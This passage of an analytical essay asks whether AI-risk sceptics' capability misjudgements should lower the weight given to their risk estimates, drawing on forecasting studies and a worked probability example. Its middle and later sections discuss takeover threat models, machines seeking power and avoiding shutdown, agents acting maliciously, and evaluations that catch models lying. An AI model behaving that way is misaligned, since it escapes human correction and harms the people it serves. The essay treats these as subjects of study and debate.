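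But Marcus did not sign the one-sentence statement that soon followed, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023), he says he is "not personally that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now". He worried more about systems that nobody controls well. In one of his scenarios, someone uses AI to manipulate the markets, Americans wrongly blame Russia, and the conflict ends in nuclear war.

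Marcus held much the same view in 2026. That September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, said on television that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, replied that machines are not trying to take over and are not yet superintelligent, though he presumes they eventually will be. Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reported on October 5 that Marcus expects AI to cost lives and thinks self-regulation is not enough. These views are consistent because AI could kill many people without killing everyone.

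Melanie Mitchell argued at the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023 that AI does not pose an existential threat, alongside Yann LeCun and against the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark. She has since told WBUR's radio series *Brainwaves* that what language models do is very different from human thinking. That describes how the models work, and a machine that thinks differently from people could still be dangerous to them.

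Bender and Timnit Gebru think the debate is about the wrong danger. After Microsoft's chatbot Sydney told a reporter that it could hack into any system on the internet, Bender described two ways to respond in a magazine profile, *You Are Not a Parrot* (Weil, 2023). One is to treat the chatbot as an agent with ill will, which she calls the "Terminator fantasy". The other is to notice that the technology encourages people to see an agent in it. When the pause letter cited the stochastic parrots paper, Bender, Gebru and their co-authors answered that the real harms come from companies that exploit workers, take people's data and gain too much power. In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna treat predictions of doom as more industry hype.

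In a 2022 debate on Scott Aaronson's blog, Steven Pinker argued that the idea of general intelligence was meaningless because people define it circularly or describe it as a magical power to solve any problem. Aaronson replied that one can at least imagine a brilliant scientist's mind running much faster. Pinker had argued in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that being clever is not the same as wanting something, so a clever machine need not want power.

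In a March 2025 article in *Science*, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, the political scientist Henry Farrell, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argue that large models are a cultural and social technology rather than agents in the making. Like writing, printing, markets and bureaucracies, the models help people use what other people know.

Hinton worked on neural networks with the connectionist David Rumelhart in the 1980s. He left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and he signed the extinction statement. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20% and recently said that the US Congress has "maybe a year" left to act.

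### The argument for discounting them

The argument for giving the sceptics' views on risk less weight goes like this:

1. They misjudged what language models would be able to do.
2. Their views on risk rest on that judgement.
3. So their views on risk deserve less weight.

Both premises have to hold for the same person, and they often don't.

| Person | Misjudged capabilities? | Main basis of the view on risk |
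|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Yes, on common sense and a slowdown | Unreliable systems, and doubt that a superintelligence would kill everyone |
| Mitchell | Made no dated forecast | Doubt that high intelligence can come without human values and common sense |
| Bender | Yes, on simple sums | No mind behind the text, and present harms |
| Gebru | Only on how often companies could afford to retrain models | Present harms |
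| Pinker | Yes, on whether larger models would repeat old blunders | Intelligence doesn't bring a wish for power |
| Gopnik | Her 2025 article describes models and does not forecast scores | Models pass on human knowledge |
| Hinton | Yes, but by expecting too much, on radiologists | Machines may soon be cleverer than people |

The argument fits part of what Marcus believes, because his confidence that AGI was not close rested on his judgement of capabilities. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he reproduces a passage he drafted in the summer of 2025, where he says that forecasts of AGI within two to three years "don't even pass the sniff test". As evidence he lists models that break the rules of chess, miscount letters and invent facts. He also saw no evidence that they could outcompete human scientists except in menial work such as completing code. Later results in mathematics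 and programming have weakened the grounds for that confidence.

But he also writes there that even 10 to 20 years would not be much time to prepare, and that society should work much harder on AI safety. If AGI is closer than he thought, the case for the policies he already supports gets stronger.

Marcus has a second reason to doubt extinction. In his reply to Coxon, he supposes for the sake of argument that machines are superintelligent and want to take over, and says that nobody has explained well how they would then kill every last person. This reason concerns war and human resilience, so GPT-5's scores don't count against it. He doesn't treat his doubt as a reason to ignore the subject. In *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, about a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that predicts extinction, he advises readers, "Don't panic. Don't dismiss."

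Anyone who discounts Marcus on these grounds also has to discount his call for regulation. Hinton's record also complicates the argument. He made a bad forecast about radiologists, and his alarm depends heavily on how capable he expects AI to become. In 2023 he said he used to think machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did. He was right about neural networks in general, which is a good reason to listen to him on how fast they may improve but a weaker reason to trust his figure of 10% to 20%, because that also depends on what such machines would do.

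### What a better capability estimate changes

The chance of a disaster that requires some advanced capability is the product of two estimates:

P(disaster) = P(capability) × P(disaster | capability)

P(capability) is the chance that systems will have the capability by some date. P(disaster | capability) is the chance of disaster if they do, or the conditional risk for short. The numbers below are invented. Suppose that in 2020 a sceptic gave systems a 10% chance of being able to do most scientific research by 2040, and thought the conditional risk was 2%. Her estimate of the danger was

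0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, or 0.2%

By 2026 she accepts that she underestimated the models and raises the capability estimate to 60%. She sees no reason to change the conditional risk, so the danger is now

0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012, or 1.2%

The models' progress has led her to correct her capability estimate, which makes her estimate of the danger six times what it was. It is still far below Hinton's. Even if she became certain that the capability was coming, it would only reach 2%. She would have to raise the conditional risk to about 17% to get to 10% with a capability estimate of 60%, and a benchmark score by itself gives her no reason to do that.

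The formula also leaves out disasters that could happen without the advanced capability. Marcus, for instance, fears that governments will use unreliable systems in war and escalate a conflict by accident. Suppose the sceptic gives such accidents a 1% chance if systems stay unreliable, and thinks the advanced capability would make systems reliable enough to prevent them. The accidents then added 0.9 percentage points to her total in 2020 and add 0.4 now, so her total rises only from 1.1% to 1.6%. People who underestimate the models may therefore overestimate some dangers and underestimate others. In practice, people also give more capable systems more responsibility, which could cancel the gain from fewer errors.

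### Whether the mistakes carry over

The sceptic can fairly leave the conditional risk at 2% only if she had separate reasons for her two estimates. If she based both on one belief, and the models' progress has undermined that belief, she should change both.

Mitchell's argument is the clearest case of such a belief. The philosopher Nick Bostrom holds that "any level of intelligence could be combined with any final goal", and imagines a superintelligent system that uses up the Earth's resources to make paperclips. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a system that is given the job of restoring carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level and decides to do so by getting rid of people. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Mitchell objects that these systems would be superintelligent without having basic common sense. She writes that human intelligence is closely tied to emotions,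 desires, a sense of self and everyday knowledge, and that it isn't clear anyone could separate them.

Like the older arguments about grammar and symbols, this is an inference from what people have to what a machine must have. Models have since solved very hard mathematical problems without a body and, as far as anyone knows, without emotions. At least some high-level reasoning therefore does not require everything that accompanies it in people. That weakens one reason for a low estimate of capability and, equally, one reason for a low estimate of conditional risk.

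However, Mitchell was partly right about common sense. Unlike the climate system in Russell's example, today's models can explain that people who want less carbon dioxide don't want to die. But Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a system could understand what its makers meant and still pursue the goal they actually gave it. Finding out whether training produces such systems requires experiments on them, since human psychology can't settle the question.

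Pinker reaches a low estimate of the risk from the opposite premise. He agrees with Bostrom that goals are separate from intelligence, and infers that an intelligent machine has no particular reason to want power. The usual objection, which Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro developed, is that a machine might seek power without valuing it for its own sake, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off. Pinker's mistake about larger GPTs doesn't affect this objection, but it is more closely related to his claim that general intelligence is meaningless. Someone who thinks intelligence consists of many specialised mechanisms would doubt both that a bigger network would stop blundering and that any machine could surpass people at everything. A single network can now translate, write code and solve mathematical problems, so this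 view of intelligence gives less reason for doubt than it did.

Bender shares a belief about agency with Gopnik and her colleagues. If a model only produces text, or only passes on what people know, the danger comes from the people who build and use it. That was a reasonable description of a chatbot in early 2023, but it fits badly with a system that works for hours, runs commands and reacts to the results. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, but also cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that today's systems can't make humanity lose control.

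A system can delete a company's files without meaning anything by its words. So even if Bender's argument about meaning is correct, it is no reason to expect little danger from agents. Gopnik and colleagues' comparison of language models to bureaucracies isn't reassuring either, because bureaucracies have helped governments do terrible things.

### Two studies of forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute has looked for a link between being right about the near future and holding a particular view of long-run risk. Its 2022 tournament included specialists and superforecasters. The specialists were the more pessimistic about AI, according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, and four months of discussion hardly moved either side. The specialists had also been less wrong about AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute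 reports the average probability that each group had given to what actually happened on four measures of AI progress:

| | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the four measures | 9.7% | 24.6% |
| Gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The groups that expected faster progress also expected more danger. But among individual participants, the researchers found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risks, and none was statistically significant.

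This is only indirect evidence about AI. The researchers measured accuracy on all 38 questions that had answers, including questions about renewable energy, carbon capture and nuclear weapons, so someone could do well overall while being wrong about AI. A score for the AI questions alone would be more relevant, but there were too few of them to rank people reliably. The result does undermine the general idea that good forecasters share one view of the distant future.

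The institute's other study looked for the causes of the disagreement. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024) describes eight weeks of discussion in the spring of 2023 between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. By the end, the median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. But the two groups gave similar forecasts of AI's capabilities. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains.

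Dividing each group's risk by its capability estimate gives a rough conditional risk:

- worried group: 0.20 / 0.88 ≈ 0.23, or 23%
- sceptics: 0.0012 / 0.90 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Dividing medians gives only approximate results, but the two figures differ by a factor of about 170, while the capability estimates are almost the same. With the capability defined this way, nearly all the disagreement is about conditional risk.

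The groups did disagree strongly, however, about how long it would take AI to get *far* beyond people in every relevant domain. The worried group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. If the capability is defined as that kind of superiority, much more of the dispute is about the capability estimate, where evidence of faster progress is relevant. The groups also differed on how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. Marcus's reply to Coxon is about the difficulty of killing everyone.

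One of the questions whose answers would most change people's minds was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Even learning that answer would on average close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. Progress in many AI capabilities was not among the strongest questions. The sceptics mostly distrusted theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations would change their views.

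They also assumed that the world usually changes slowly. In the 2022 tournament, a simple rule predicting no change did at least as well as individual forecasters across all the questions, so the assumption is sensible in general, but it led to poor forecasts about AI. A sceptic who got AI progress wrong for this reason should at least ask whether the same assumption explains her low estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

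The study can't show how common such reasoning is among linguists or psychologists. It had only 22 participants, nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and most of the worried group came through referrals from the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and from the effective altruism movement. Several sceptics also found even their own low estimates uncomfortably high, and one wrote that 1% was "a high risk". The sceptic in the worked example, whose estimate rose to 1.2%, might therefore want much the same policies as someone whose estimate is 20%.

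### Where their expertise is direct

Knowing how people think doesn't make someone an expert on investors, governments or war. Marcus argues that people who warned of imminent doom made the AI companies richer, because investors took the warnings as a sign of the technology's power. He may be right, but he offers no evidence that separates the effect of the warnings from the effect of the products. He also complains that those people know nothing about how war works, but a psychologist has no special training in that either. Both sides are doing what Ballantyne calls trespassing, which is passing judgment on questions outside their own expertise.

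The case is different for anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human qualities in nonhuman things. Linguists study how listeners work out what a speaker intends, and psychologists study how people attribute thoughts to others. When Bender told Weil that "we haven't learned how to stop imagining the mind behind it", she was talking about people. Her mistake about GPT-2 and sums doesn't make her a worse judge of that. If anything, it makes her warning more urgent, because a program that writes better than she expected will also mislead people more easily. The same goes for misplaced trust, where the parrots paper's predictions have held up well.

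Cognitive scientists also know how tests go wrong. Mitchell borrows the term "wishful mnemonic" from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 that programmers called parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" and then believed the label. He suggested calling such a part "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood something. Mitchell sees the same problem in benchmarks. After models beat people on tests with names like "General Language Understanding Evaluation", newspapers announced that computers were better than humans at reading, although the tests covered only a narrow version of the skill and often allowed shortcuts.

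Safety tests have the same weakness. A researcher might put a model in an invented office, give it a motive to lie, and record its lie as "deception". The model may have been pursuing a goal, or it may have been continuing the kind of story in which the character lies, as GPT-3 did when it moved the keys. Controls like those Kosinski added to his false-belief tasks, such as versions of the scene in which lying gains nothing, could help tell these apart. A test can also miss a danger. A laboratory that saw only GPT-4's poor score on the faux pas stories would have missed an ability that a differently worded question revealed.

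Both groups in the 2023 study said that evaluations of dangerous abilities would be among the most informative evidence they could get. Psychologists who have spent their careers testing children and animals that can't explain their answers are among the people best placed to judge whether such an evaluation measures the ability it is named for. Several of these psychologists were sceptics who were wrong about how far the models would get.
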